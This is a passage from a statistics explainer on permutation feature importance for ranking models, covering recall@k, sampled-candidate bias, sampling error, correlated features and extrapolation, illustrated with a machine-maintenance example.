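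PR-AUC is not a substitute for recall@k, even though it emphasizes the top of the list. Arun and colleagues computed both areas over rows pooled from many queries, so a feature that shifts all of a query's scores can change the areas without reordering any list. Neither area has a cut-off at the number of items users look at.

The choice of outcome can matter as much as the choice of metric. In the same study, one group of content features scored −0.042% on AUC for closeups and +8.385% for clickthroughs. In *DTN*, Bi, Lian and colleagues (2024) found a similar split in the ranking model of Shopee, an online marketplace. Of nearly 400 features, a numerical summary of the product's image ranked third by drop in AUC when clicked items counted as relevant, and 334th when purchased items did.

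### Ranking against a sample of candidates

A recommendation catalog can hold millions of items, so researchers often rank each relevant item against a small random sample of irrelevant ones. Krichene and Rendle showed that this sampling can reverse the order of two models on recall@k, even if the evaluator averages over unlimited samples. The shuffling test can have the same problem, because a drop compares one model's rankings on intact and shuffled data.

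Suppose the relevant item has rank $r$ among all $n$ candidates, and the evaluator draws $m$ irrelevant items at random. Each has a probability of $(r-1)/(n-1)$ of ranking above the relevant item. As Krichene and Rendle show, the rank in the sample then follows

$$\tilde r \sim 1 + \text{Binomial}\!\left(m, \frac{r-1}{n-1}\right).$$

With 10,000 candidates and 99 sampled items, a relevant item at rank 100 has about one sampled item above it. It almost always makes the sample's top ten, although it is far outside the full list's top ten. Sampled recall@10 therefore behaves more like recall@1000 on the full list.

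Krichene and Rendle's simplest correction scales the sampled rank back up to the full list before applying the metric:

$$\hat r = 1 + \frac{(n-1)(\tilde r - 1)}{m}$$

A sampled rank of 1 stays at 1, and a sampled rank of 2 becomes 102. Corrected recall@10 therefore counts only items that come first in their sample. The effect on the drop is large for two shuffles that move a relevant item by different amounts:

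| Effect of the shuffle on the item's full rank | Exact drop in recall@10 | Expected drop, sampled | Expected drop, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 5 to 100 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.59 |
| From 500 to 3,000 | 0 | 0.97 | 0.01 |

Without the correction, the feature that keeps an item in the top ten looks useless, and the feature that only affects ranks far down the list looks essential. The correction puts the two features in the right order of importance but still understates the drop in recall@k for the first by about 40%.

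The problem also appears with real recommenders. Krichene and Rendle tested three on film ratings from 6,040 users, with 100 sampled films per user, and sampled recall@10 ranked them in the opposite order from recall@10 on the full catalog. For two of the recommenders, identifying the better one with uncorrected metrics took more than 1,000 sampled films, about a third of the catalog. With a more elaborate correction, which balances bias against variance, it took fewer than 60. They advise avoiding sampling where possible and correcting for it otherwise.

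*Towards Reliable Item Sampling for Recommendation Evaluation* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work showing that sampled recall@k approximates full recall at a much larger cut-off, which grows roughly in proportion to k. The paper also describes a "blind spot" at the top of the list. If an item comes first in a sample of 100 from 10,000, this suggests that it ranks somewhere in the top 100 overall, but cannot show whether it ranks 5th or 50th. The paper proposes repeatedly doubling the sample for any user whose relevant item comes first, until another item outranks it or the sample reaches a set limit. This uses the extra computation only for the users whose recall at a small cut-off is hardest to measure.

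Sampling can also change the apparent value of a model component. Yu and Ha (2026), in *Back to All-Entity Ranking*, compared two versions of a model that predicts which item a user will interact with next. One version adds a component that counts the user's past interactions with each candidate. They measured mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the correct item's rank. On Wikipedia data, the component raised the metric by 0.0037 with 20 sampled candidates, a gain too small to distinguish from zero, but lowered it by 0.0266 with the full catalog. After training with a different objective, the component raised the metric by 0.0345 with sampled candidates and by 0.0629 with the full catalog.

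Yu and Ha trained the two versions separately instead of running a shuffling test, but the mechanism they describe would affect such a test too. In a small random sample, the correct item is often the only one the user has interacted with before, so a rough signal of past contact is enough to rank it first. In the full catalog, the model also has to distinguish it from all the other items the user has interacted with. Sampling therefore favors features that separate broad groups of items over features that make fine distinctions within those groups.

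For catalogs of under 1,000 items, Yu and Ha found that scoring every candidate took less than 6 milliseconds per prediction. Lists of machines at a site are much shorter, so the maintenance company has no reason to score only a sample of the machines.

### Reporting a range of cut-offs

An importance chart for a ranking model should show the drop at several values of k, but published charts often use only one. For example, *Learning to Accelerate Decomposition for Multi-Directional 3D Printing* (2020) evaluates its ranking model by NDCG at each position from 1 to 5 but measures permutation importance only by NDCG@5.

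Measuring recall at additional values of k takes almost no extra computation, because the analyst has already scored and sorted every list after the shuffle and doesn't need to run the model again. For this reason, the scikit-learn function accepts several metrics at once and reuses the predictions for all of them.

The main value of k should be the number of items that someone will act on, and the analyst should fix it before looking at the drops. Otherwise the analyst could easily pick the cut-off that makes a favored feature look important. If the crew at the example site usually inspects two machines but sometimes has time for three, the chart should show both, along with k = 1 and k = 4. It should show each drop beside the intact recall@k and the random-order value $k/n$, and give the number of relevant items and candidates in a typical list. A column for NDCG or AUC shows whether a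 feature with no drop at these cut-offs affects the order elsewhere in the list.

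## Sampling error in the measured drop

The drops for the five-machine site are exact. A company with thousands of machines has to estimate its drops from a few shuffles, and its held-out queries are a sample of all the rankings that the model will produce. The model is also just one of many that the same training procedure could have produced. The measured drop can therefore be off for three reasons:

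| Source of random error | What could have been different | What reduces the error |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle | Which values each machine received | More shuffles or more queries |
| Queries | Which sites are in the held-out data | More queries |
| Training run | Which model the training produced | More training runs |

Repeating the shuffle helps only with the error in the top row. (Errors in the recorded readings are a separate problem.)

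### The luck of the shuffle

The drop is an average over all permitted permutations, so one permutation drawn at random gives an unbiased estimate of it. If the analyst averages $R$ independent shuffles, the estimate remains unbiased and its variance is

$$\text{Var}\big(\widehat{\text{drop}}_R\big) = \frac{\sigma^2}{R},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of recall@k from one shuffle to the next, with the data and the model held fixed.

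After a shuffle of vibration at the example site, the crew's two inspections find two failures 30% of the time, one 60% of the time and none 10% of the time. A single shuffle therefore gives a drop in recall@2 of 0, 0.333 or 0.667. The standard deviation around the exact drop of 0.267 is 0.2. Averaging ten shuffles reduces it to 0.063, and averaging a hundred to 0.02.

Arun and colleagues show how $\sigma^2$ depends on the size of the dataset when the metric is AUC. Their argument has four steps:

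1. Take any permutation of the feature and swap the values of two rows. In a row-wise model, only those two rows' scores change.
2. AUC compares each of the $n_+$ relevant rows with each of the $n_-$ irrelevant ones, which makes $n_+n_-$ pairs. The swap affects only pairs that include one of the two rows, and there are at most $2n$ of these among $n$ rows.
3. The swap therefore changes AUC by at most $c = 2n/(n_+n_-)$. If both kinds of row grow in proportion to $n$, $c$ is of order $1/n$.
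4. A known inequality for random permutations limits the variance to a constant times $nc^2$, which is also of order $1/n$.

With ten times as many rows, this limit on the standard deviation falls by a factor of $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.16. The argument fails for models that score a list jointly, because a swap can change many scores, but the $1/R$ rule still holds for them.

Arun and colleagues do not cover recall@k. The derivation here adapts their argument to it. Suppose there are $N$ queries, each with $m$ candidates and $r$ relevant items. A change in one candidate's score can move at most one item out of the top k and one item in, so the number of relevant items there changes by at most one. A swap changes two scores, so it changes the total number of relevant items found by at most two. Each is worth $1/(rN)$ in average recall, which gives

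$$c = \frac{2}{rN}, \qquad \sigma^2 \le C\,(Nm)\,c^2 = \frac{4Cm}{r^2N},$$

where $C$ is the constant in the inequality. If queries differ in their number of relevant items, the smallest number gives a safe limit. For lists of a given kind, the variance is of order $1/N$, so what matters is the number of queries and not the number of rows.

A within-query shuffle allows a simpler limit. Recall for each query lies between 0 and 1, so its variance is at most 1/4. Because each query is shuffled independently, the variance of the average over $N$ queries is at most $1/(4N)$, even for a joint model, as long as the model scores each list separately. A dataset of 150,000 rows in lists of 1,000 candidates has only 150 queries, so the standard deviation of recall@k from the shuffle alone could be as high as 0.041.

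### More data or more shuffles

Arun and colleagues tested the predicted rate on 381 groups of features at Pinterest. They shuffled each group ten times on 15,000 examples and ten times on 150,000, and measured AUC and PR-AUC for two predicted actions. With the larger sample, the median standard deviation between shuffles was 2.58 to 3.16 times smaller, close to the predicted $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.16$. The proof doesn't cover PR-AUC, so the PR-AUC results are only empirical. The two samples may also have differed in composition.

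Arun and colleagues also compared ten shuffles of 15,000 examples with one shuffle of 150,000, which takes the same number of model evaluations. The feature ranking from the single shuffle agreed better with a reference ranking from 1.5 million examples, with a rank correlation 0.11 to 0.28 higher, depending on the metric and the action. They conclude that one shuffle is enough to rank features at about 150,000 examples, and they suggest three to five for smaller samples or noisy metrics. They did not test whether the drop for any single feature was accurate.

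A short calculation shows why more data also wins for recall@k. Suppose the analyst samples $N$ queries independently and shuffles within each query $R$ times. Then

$$\text{Var}\big(\widehat{\text{drop}}\big) = \frac{1}{N}\left(\tau^2 + \frac{\omega^2}{R}\right),$$

where $\tau^2$ is the variance of the true drop from query to query, and $\omega^2$ is the average variance between shuffles of the same query. More shuffles reduce only the $\omega^2$ term, while more queries reduce both. If the analyst can afford to score $B = NR$ shuffled lists, the variance is $(R\tau^2 + \omega^2)/B$, which is lowest when $R = 1$. For example, one shuffle at each of 100 sites takes as much scoring as 100 shuffles at one site, but only the 100 sites show how much the drop varies between sites. Once the analyst has used every available query, extra shuffles are still worthwhile until $\omega^2/R$ is small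 compared with $\tau^2$.

In a simulation in *Confident Feature Ranking*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2023) found that the standard deviation of the importance scores fell as the number of observations grew but hardly changed with the number of shuffles. They used the true formula for the outcome as the model, which removed any error from training, and repeated each set-up 100 times. They measured loss on individual observations. For recall@k, the equivalent of an observation is a query.

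### Replacing random shuffles with one fixed permutation

*One Permutation Is All You Need* (Dorador, 2025) proposes a method that removes the randomness of shuffling. It sorts a feature's values and gives each row the value half the list away from its own, wrapping around at the end. The feature's importance is the average absolute change in the model's predictions, rescaled so that all features' scores sum to one.

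Dorador tested the method in 192 simulated scenarios with linear and logistic models, which are simple enough that the correct importances are known. In the 48 scenarios with linear regression and a linear outcome, the method's importances had an average correlation of 0.953 with the correct ones, compared with 0.910 for ten random shuffles. The fixed permutation took 25 milliseconds on average, and the random shuffles took 98.

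These results don't carry over directly to a drop in recall@k. A random shuffle makes a feature uninformative, but shifting a long list by half its length produces new ranks that have a correlation of −0.5 with the old ones. Rows with high values tend to receive low ones, so the shifted values are misleading. This matters less for Dorador's score, which measures how much predictions change, not whether they get worse.

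At the five-machine site, recall@2 drops by 0.333 if each machine receives the vibration reading two places higher in sorted order, and by 0.667 if each receives the reading two places lower. The average drop over all permutations is 0.267. When the target is this average, $B$ random shuffles have a mean squared error of $\sigma^2/B$. Dorador proves that a fixed permutation has a lower mean squared error only if its squared error is smaller than that of the shuffles. With $\sigma = 0.2$, the upward shift is better than eight random shuffles but worse than ten, while the downward shift is worse than a single random shuffle.

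Fixing the permutation or saving the random seed makes the result reproducible, but neither reduces the error from the choice of queries or the training run.

### A drop measured on 200 queries

Suppose we test a ranking model on 200 held-out queries with one relevant item each. On the intact data, the model places the relevant item in the top k for 120 queries. After one within-query shuffle of a feature, it loses 24 of these hits and gains 14 others, which leaves 110. Recall@k falls from 0.60 to 0.55, a drop of 0.05.

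To find the standard error, the analyst computes the fall in recall for each query. It is 1 for the 24 lost hits, −1 for the 14 gained hits and 0 for the other 162 queries. The variance of these values and the standard error of their average are

$$s^2 = \frac{24 + 14 - 200 \times 0.05^2}{199} = 0.188, \qquad \text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.188}{200}} = 0.031.$$

The 95% interval is $0.05 \pm 1.96 \times 0.031$, or about −0.01 to 0.11, so the data are compatible with no drop and with one twice as large as the estimate. At the same rates of loss and gain, the company would need about 290 queries for the interval to exclude zero, and 800 to halve its width.

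This paired calculation compares each query with itself, which removes differences in difficulty between queries. Treating the 120 hits and 110 hits as results from two separate samples would include those differences and give a standard error of 0.049.

The paired interval accounts for variation from both random shuffling and the sampling of queries, because each query had its own random shuffle. The standard deviation that scikit-learn reports across repeated shuffles accounts only for the shuffling, so it can be close to zero even when the company has too few queries to tell whether the feature matters.

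### Resampling whole queries

The bootstrap gives a similar interval without a formula, and it works for any number of relevant items per query. The analyst draws 200 queries at random with replacement from the original 200, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and averages their falls in recall. The analyst repeats this several thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the averages as the interval. The fall for each query has already been computed, so the bootstrap doesn't require running the model again.

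The analyst should resample whole queries, not machines. Resampling machines would create lists that never existed, such as a site with two copies of machine A and no machine C. Treating machines as independent observations would also overstate the evidence, because 200 sites with 50 machines each provide 200 recall values, not 10,000. If the company ranks each site every month for a year, the twelve queries from one site share the same machines, so the analyst should resample sites and keep each site's queries together.

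The bootstrap fails when the shuffle doesn't change recall@k for any sampled query. Every resample then gives a drop of exactly zero, so the interval has zero width. But if the shuffle changed recall@k for 1.5% of queries in the long run, a sample of 200 would have about a 5% chance of containing none of them. A feature that matters only during rare alarms could easily go unnoticed in a sample of this size.

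### Comparing many features

Importance charts usually show dozens of features, which makes chance findings likely. Suppose 40 features each help some queries and harm others, with a true average drop of zero. On average, two of their 95% confidence intervals will exclude zero by chance. If the errors were independent, the probability of at least one false finding would be 87%.

*xplainfi* (Burk, Ewald and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a software package for feature importance, describes two kinds of correction. Holm's method limits the probability of at least one false finding, which suits a study meant to confirm a specific claim. The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false findings among the features declared important, which is often enough for exploratory work.

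People often care more about the order of the features than about the size of each drop, and the order can be less certain than it looks. Neuhof and Benjamini show this with SHAP values, a different importance measure, for a model of bicycle rentals. Across 1,000 samples of 50 observations each, the features came out in one order in 69.4% of samples, and working day and month swapped places in 29.1%.

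Neuhof and Benjamini's method compares every pair of features with a paired test, corrects for the number of tests, and counts how many features are clearly above or below each one. These counts give an interval for each feature's rank. In the bicycle example, working day ranked fourth of seven, with an interval from third to fifth. For recall@k, the analyst can run each paired test on the per-query differences between two features' drops in recall. Neuhof and Benjamini found that a simpler approach, ranking the features in each bootstrap sample and taking the middle 95% of each feature's ranks, did not give reliable intervals.

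Pinterest instead checks whether a feature's importance is stable over time. Under its default rule, a feature becomes a candidate for removal only if its average importance is low, its rank stays near the bottom and its importance shows no upward trend. Each daily run uses the latest production model, so the scores vary with the shuffle, the data and the model, as well as with real changes in how people use the site.

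### Different models from the same data

The claim determines whether the training run matters. Burk and colleagues distinguish a feature's importance to one fixed model from its importance to a learner, the training procedure that produces such models. A company that wants to know what happens if a sensor feed fails tomorrow needs only the drop for its deployed model, but if it plans to retrain every month, it also needs to know how much the drop varies between models.

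To measure that variation, the analyst splits the data into training and test sets several times, trains a new model on each training set and computes the drop on the matching test set. The training sets overlap, so the results are not independent and the usual standard error is too small. Burk and colleagues' software uses a correction by Nadeau and Bengio. For $J$ splits, it replaces the factor $1/J$ in the variance of the average with

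$$\frac{1}{J} + \frac{n_{\text{test}}}{n_{\text{train}}}.$$

With 25 splits and 90% of the data in each training set, the factor rises from 0.04 to 0.151, which nearly doubles the standard error.

As the vibration-only model showed, equally good models can differ in their reliance on a feature. To describe how far they can differ, Fisher and colleagues define the Rashomon set as all models in a chosen class $\mathcal{F}$ whose expected loss is at most $\epsilon$ above that of a reference model:

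$$\mathcal{R}(\epsilon) = \{f \in \mathcal{F} : \mathbb{E}L(f) \le \mathbb{E}L(f_{\text{ref}}) + \epsilon\}.$$

The name comes from a film in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same event. Fisher and colleagues use the term "model class reliance" for the range of reliance across this set.

For the five-machine site, consider all models of the form

$$\text{score} = w \times \text{vibration} + \text{age}.$$

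Every model with $w$ above 0.5 places A, B and C in the top three, so its recall@3 is 1. With $w = 4$, shuffling age never changes which machines are in the top three, and the drop is zero. With $w = 2$, as in the original model, the drop is 0.144. With $w = 0.6$ it is 0.267, the highest for any of these models. These drops are exact, so the range from 0 to 0.267 doesn't come from sampling error, and more shuffles at this site would not narrow it. Data from more sites might narrow it by showing that some values of $w$ predict worse than others.

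The choice among good models can greatly change the feature ranking. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) compared the ranking from the single best decision tree with the ranking from at least 10,000 near-optimal trees, measuring importance by removing features instead of shuffling them. The rank correlation was 0.71 on a diabetes dataset but −0.22 on a banking dataset, where using 100 trees instead of one raised it to 0.64. But in *CASHomon Sets* (2026), which computed permutation importance for near-optimal models of several types, the models agreed closely on one of the tasks.

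The full range is hard to find for complex models. Fisher and colleagues gave methods for linear and kernel models but left the problem open for neural networks. A practical substitute is to train several models with different random seeds, keep those with nearly the best recall@k, and report the lowest and highest drops. The true range may be wider, because these runs may miss equally good models that rely on other features.

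Another option is to combine the models into an ensemble that averages their predictions, then measure feature importance on the ensemble. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues, 2026) compared this with averaging the importances of the individual models, to see which came closer to a feature's importance to the best possible predictor. The ensemble came closer for refit importance, which is the loss of performance when the model is retrained without the feature. Averaging the individual models' scores removes some random variation but leaves the error from each model's poor predictions.

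The advantage is much smaller for permutation importance. The test uses the same model before and after the shuffle, so much of the error from imperfect training cancels out in the difference between the two results. Paillard and colleagues' theory also assumes that every combination of feature values can occur, and it applies to smooth losses, not to recall@k. An ensemble's drop describes the ensemble, so a company that deploys a single model still has to run the test on that model.

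## Correlated features and what the drop says about association

Suppose the company fits a second vibration sensor to every machine, and the two sensors always give the same reading. A retrained model could split the weight on vibration equally between them:

$$\text{score} = \text{sensor}_1 + \text{sensor}_2 + \text{age}.$$

Every machine keeps its old score and rank. But shuffling the first sensor's readings now lowers recall@2 by only 0.141 and recall@3 by 0.178, compared with 0.267 and 0.389 when there was one sensor (with ties broken at random). The drops are smaller because the second sensor still supplies half of the vibration term.

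Correlation can also increase the drop, even for a feature that has nothing to do with failures. Both effects are easiest to derive for squared error, where the score of a linear model has an exact formula.

### The shuffling score of a linear model

The linear model with the lowest expected squared error, $f(X) = \beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j X_j$, has error $e = Y - f(X)$. This error has mean zero and is uncorrelated with every feature, because otherwise changing the coefficients would lower the expected squared error.

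Shuffling feature $j$ replaces $X_j$ with a value $X_j'$ that has the same distribution but is independent of everything else in the row. The error becomes $e + \beta_j(X_j - X_j')$, and its expected square is

$$\mathbb{E}[e^2] + 2\beta_j\,\mathbb{E}\big[e\,(X_j - X_j')\big] + \beta_j^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(X_j - X_j')^2\big].$$

The first term is the loss before the shuffle. The second is zero, because $e$ is uncorrelated with $X_j$ and independent of $X_j'$. In the third, the expected squared difference between two independent draws is twice their variance. The increase in loss is therefore

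$$\text{score}_j = 2\,\beta_j^2\,\text{Var}(X_j).$$

Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, prove the same result for a finite sample. (They later published the work with Siyu Zhou as *Unrestricted Permutation Forces Extrapolation*.)

The correlation between features does not appear in the formula, so it can affect the score only through the coefficient. If the outcome depends on $X_1$ alone and $X_2$ is correlated with $X_1$, then $\beta_2 = 0$ and shuffling $X_2$ does not reduce performance, however strong the correlation.

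Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, give a version for models of any form. If the model predicts perfectly, a feature's permutation importance under squared error is the average squared change in the model's predictions when that feature is shuffled.

### How substitutes hide importance

A single feature with coefficient $\beta$ scores $2\beta^2\text{Var}(X)$. If two identical features share the weight equally, each has coefficient $\beta/2$ and scores a quarter as much. With $m$ copies, each scores $1/m^2$ as much, so ten copies of an important feature would each have 1% of its original score.

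Shuffling the copies together, with the same permutation, restores the full score. For any two features, the joint score is

$$2\beta_1^2\text{Var}(X_1) + 2\beta_2^2\text{Var}(X_2) + 4\beta_1\beta_2\text{Cov}(X_1, X_2).$$

The first two terms are the separate scores, and the third depends on the covariance. As Hooker and Mentch point out, this is why an analyst cannot work out the joint importance from the separate scores alone.

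Because of the cut-off, recall@k can miss a feature's effect on the scores. Suppose each machine has four identical vibration sensors, each with a weight of 0.5. Shuffling one of them can raise D's score to at most 7, while C's score never falls below 7.35. E's score stays even lower than D's, so the three failed machines always take the first three places. Each sensor therefore has a drop of zero at every k, but shuffling all four together lowers recall@2 by 0.267, as before. An analyst who removed every feature with a zero drop would remove all four sensors and leave the crew with only age to rank by. An analyst can check for this by shuffling all the candidates for removal together, as Pinterest did with its 189 groups of features.

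Real sensors rarely agree exactly, and the noise in each one affects how a model divides the weight between them.

### How correlation inflates the drop

Two identical features don't have to share the weight equally. Weights of $w$ and $\beta - w$ give the same predictions for every value of $w$, so the first feature's score, $2w^2\text{Var}(X)$, can be zero or as large as we like.

Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, use this freedom to build a counterexample with $\beta = 0$. The outcome $Y$ and the feature $X_1$ are independent, both with mean 0 and variance 1. The second feature is a copy, $X_2 = X_1$, and the model predicts

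$$f(x) = x_1 - x_2.$$

On real data, the prediction $X_1 - X_2$ is always zero, which is the best possible prediction, and the expected squared error is 1. Shuffling $X_1$ stops the two features from canceling and raises the expected squared error to 3, the variance of $Y - X_1' + X_2$, so the score is 2. The loss triples although neither feature is associated with the outcome.

The same thing can happen in a ranking. Suppose the company records each machine's tag number in two databases, and the tags at the five-machine site are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, handed out at random. A model might use the score

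$$\text{score} = 2 \times \text{vibration} + \text{age} + 10 \times (\text{tag}_1 - \text{tag}_2).$$

The last term is zero for every machine, so the model ranks them exactly as the original does. But once the analyst shuffles the first tag column, the differences between the tags outweigh the whole 3-to-11 range of the original scores. Averaged over all shuffles and all ways of assigning the tags, recall@2 falls by 0.245 and recall@3 by 0.374, almost the same as the drops for vibration. With a weight of 0.01 instead of 10, the drop for the tag would be zero. No amount of real data could distinguish the two models, because the term never affects a real score.

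Ordinary training can produce such a term. Ewald and colleagues simulated 10,000 rows with five features and trained on 70% of them. $X_2$ was a nearly exact copy of $X_1$, and both were unrelated to the outcome. $X_4$ was a noisier copy of $X_3$, and the outcome depended on $X_4$, $X_5$ and their product. A linear model with pairwise interactions explained 99.7% of the variance in the test data but included the term $0.36x_1 - 0.36x_2$. By the formula above, shuffling $x_1$ adds $2 \times 0.36^2 \approx 0.26$ to the squared error through this term alone, about 25 times the model's test error of 0.0103.

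The shuffling test marked $X_1$ and $X_2$ as relevant. It missed $X_3$, which is associated with the outcome through $X_4$, presumably because the model relied mainly on $X_4$.

### Extrapolation

The tag term does no harm until the shuffle creates a machine with two different tags. Shuffling one of several correlated features forces the model to extrapolate, which means scoring feature combinations that do not occur in its data. Borgonovo and colleagues mention datasets in which shuffling can produce retired children, or people who finished high school before they were born. At a machine site, it could produce a month-old machine with ten years of running hours.

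Hooker and Mentch tested random forests on such rows. In one simulation, the outcome was $x_1$ plus a little noise, and $x_2$ had no effect on the outcome but had a correlation of 0.9 with $x_1$. The 200 training points lay along the diagonal of a square, and shuffling scattered them across the whole square.

Each tree in a forest predicts the average outcome of the training cases in the same leaf, the final group that its splits lead to. There are almost no training cases in the corner where $x_1$ is high and $x_2$ is low, so a leaf covering that corner takes in cases from one end of the diagonal or the other. Some trees therefore average cases with a high $x_1$, and others average cases with a low one. The forest's prediction there depends on $x_2$ even though the outcome does not. When 100 neural networks were trained on this kind of data, their predictions disagreed more the farther a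 point was from the diagonal.

Their main simulation had ten features, each uniform between 0 and 1, with these coefficients:

| Feature | $x_1$ to $x_5$ | $x_6$ | $x_7$ | $x_8$ | $x_9$ | $x_{10}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.5 |

Only $x_1$ and $x_2$ could be correlated. With 2,000 observations and no correlation, random forests, neural networks and linear models all ranked the features in the correct order. With a correlation of 0.9, the forests and networks inflated the importance of $x_1$ and $x_2$. They ranked both above $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$, although all five have the same coefficient, and often above $x_9$, which has a larger one. The true relationship was linear, so the linear models predicted well even where there were no data and still ranked the features correctly.

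Hooker and Mentch lowered the coefficients of $x_1$ and $x_2$ to 0.8 and varied the sample from 100 to 5,000 observations. The inflation disappeared in the larger samples when the correlation was weak, but when the correlation was strong, it only shrank and was still present at 5,000 observations.

A single extremely high score can multiply the squared error, but it has a limited effect on recall@k because it gives a machine only one place in the top k. If old machines are mostly at hot sites, shuffling age across all rows creates combinations of age and climate that the company has never seen. Shuffling within each site avoids this, but it still breaks correlations among machines at the same site, such as the one between age and running hours.

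### TRIP, a test for extrapolation

Foote and Krizanc (2025), in *TRIP*, propose a test that warns when extrapolation may have distorted a random forest's importance scores. It works as follows:

1. Before training, add a baseline feature of random numbers that is independent of everything else.
2. Shuffle the feature under test and run the rows through the forest. For each row, measure the average distance to the training cases that share its leaves.
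3. Do the same after shuffling the baseline feature, and take the average difference between the two distances.
4. Randomly swap the two distances within each row's pair, many times, and count how often the average difference comes out more extreme than the real one. This share is the p-value.

A low p-value means that shuffling the feature moves rows unusually far from the data behind their predictions.

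Foote and Krizanc first tested the method on 500 simulated rows in which the outcome was the sum of eight features plus noise. Two features had a correlation of 0.75, and their p-values were between 0.0001 and 0.0002. The median p-values for the six independent features were well above 0.5. The test also flagged two features that were the sine and cosine of the same random angle. These depend on each other but have zero correlation, so a correlation table would not have shown the dependence.

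Another simulation had two groups of three features, with correlations of 0.75 within each group, and two independent features. Ordinary permutation ranked the independent features as the least important. But conditional permutation, which draws a feature's new values from its distribution given the other features, ranked them as the most important. TRIP flagged only the six correlated features. When the correlation was 0.25, the scores were barely inflated and most p-values were between about 0.3 and 0.75.

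The test becomes unreliable when there are many features, because distances between rows become too similar to compare. In simulations with 50 to 150 rows, p-values for dependent features rose as the number of features grew from 10 to 250. For a prostate cancer dataset, Foote and Krizanc kept the 630 most variable of 12,600 genes and combined them into seven components before applying the test. The three components with the lowest p-values also had the largest gaps between ordinary and conditional importance, but the test set had only 34 patients, too few for a firm result.

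Using conditional importance as the ground truth makes the inflation look larger than it is. Conditional permutation gives correlated features lower scores even for a correct linear model, which makes no extrapolation errors. For two normally distributed features with a correlation of 0.75, the conditional score is 44% of the ordinary one. TRIP detects unusual combinations of features, but a low p-value does not measure how much of a feature's score comes from bad predictions.

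### What a drop implies about unconditional association

A feature has an unconditional association with the outcome if knowing that feature alone helps to predict it. Ewald and colleagues set out the premises under which a shuffling score reveals this:

| Score | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Not zero | Given the outcome, the feature is independent of the other features | The feature and the outcome are associated |
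| Zero | The same premise; the feature is also independent of the other features overall; the model is the best possible under cross-entropy loss | The feature and the outcome are not associated |

Cross-entropy loss scores a model's predicted probabilities, so the best possible model under it predicts the whole distribution of the outcome correctly.

To see why the first rule holds, suppose that the feature is independent of the outcome, and also independent of the other features given the outcome. It is then independent of the outcome and the other features jointly, so shuffled rows have the same distribution as real ones and the expected score is zero. A non-zero expected score therefore means that at least one of the two assumptions is false.

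This argument doesn't depend on the loss, so it extends to recall@k with a within-site shuffle. The premise is now that if the feature had no link to failures at a site, every ordering of its values across the site's whole list of machines would be equally likely, whatever the machines' other features and outcomes.

The example of $x_1 - x_2$ shows what can happen when the premise fails. Ewald and colleagues show that requiring the features to be independent of each other is not enough to prevent this. Suppose that each of two valves is open half the time, independently of the other, and a machine fails when exactly one is open. Knowing the state of one valve leaves the risk of failure at 50%, so neither valve has an unconditional association with failure. But a model that uses both valves predicts perfectly, and shuffling either one reduces its accuracy to chance. The premise fails because,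 among the machines that failed, an open first valve means a closed second one.

The second rule requires a good model because a model may not use a feature that carries information. In Ewald and colleagues' example, a feature changes how widely the outcome varies but not its average. The best predictor under squared error doesn't use the feature, so the feature's score is zero despite its association with the outcome.

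The second rule does not hold for recall@k, even for a model with perfect probabilities, because the drop is zero whenever shuffling moves no machine into or out of the top k.

### The dispute over conditional association

A feature has a conditional association with the outcome if it still helps predict the outcome when all the other features are known. A feature can have a conditional association without an unconditional one, as each valve does with failure, or an unconditional association without a conditional one, as happens when it merely correlates with the true cause.

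Ewald and colleagues conclude that ordinary permutation importance relates to unconditional association and is unsuitable for detecting conditional association. Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, argue the opposite. They consider the ideal predictor, $m(X) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X]$, and assume that the outcome is $m(X)$ plus noise that is independent of the features. Under squared error, their argument has three steps:

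1. The score equals the average squared change in the ideal prediction when the feature is shuffled.
2. The score is zero only if shuffling never changes the prediction, which means that $m$ does not depend on the feature.
3. The features affect the outcome only through $m$, so $m$ ignores a feature exactly when that feature has no conditional association with the outcome.

They prove a similar result for classification and for other strictly convex losses. They also point out that the premises in Ewald and colleagues' rule for a zero score exclude conditional association as well.

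The two sides are partly answering different questions. Ewald and colleagues ask what a given model's score shows, while Reyero Lobo and colleagues treat the model as an estimate of the ideal predictor and ask what the ideal predictor's score would be. But $x_1 - x_2$ is itself an ideal predictor on real data, so to exclude it Reyero Lobo and colleagues need the further assumption that no feature is an exact function of the others.

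That assumption is not enough, because the ideal predictor is an average over real cases and has no defined value for combinations of features that never occur. If two features always lie within 0.1 of each other, neither is an exact function of the other, but most shuffled pairs still fall outside the data. The score then depends on what the predictor's formula gives for those pairs. Their conclusion holds if every shuffled combination can occur, or if irrelevant features still have no effect on the predictor's output outside the data.

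Reyero Lobo and colleagues' result also depends on the assumption about noise, which excludes Ewald and colleagues' example of a feature that affects only the spread of the outcome. Reyero Lobo and colleagues acknowledge that their result fails in that case.

They dismiss the $0.36x_1 - 0.36x_2$ term as an estimation error, and a rough calculation supports them. $X_2$ differed from $X_1$ by noise with a standard deviation of 0.001, and the noise in the outcome had a standard deviation of 0.1. With 7,000 training rows, the standard error of the coefficient on $x_1$ is about

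$$\frac{0.1}{0.001 \times \sqrt{7000}} \approx 1.2,$$

so 0.36 is well within the range of chance. The ideal coefficient is zero. But reducing the standard error to 0.01 would take about 100 million rows, which is little comfort to an analyst who has 7,000.

Reyero Lobo and colleagues therefore also assume, for fitted models, that shuffling an irrelevant feature affects the model's predictions less and less as the training data grow. They tested this in eight simulated settings, with correlations of up to 0.9 and models including random forests, gradient boosting and neural networks. Irrelevant features had negligible importance overall, although they had small positive scores in neural networks and nearest-neighbor models in some highly correlated settings. They also added an irrelevant feature to data on bicycle rentals. It had a correlation of 0.9 with a combination of the real features,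 and its permutation importance was close to zero.

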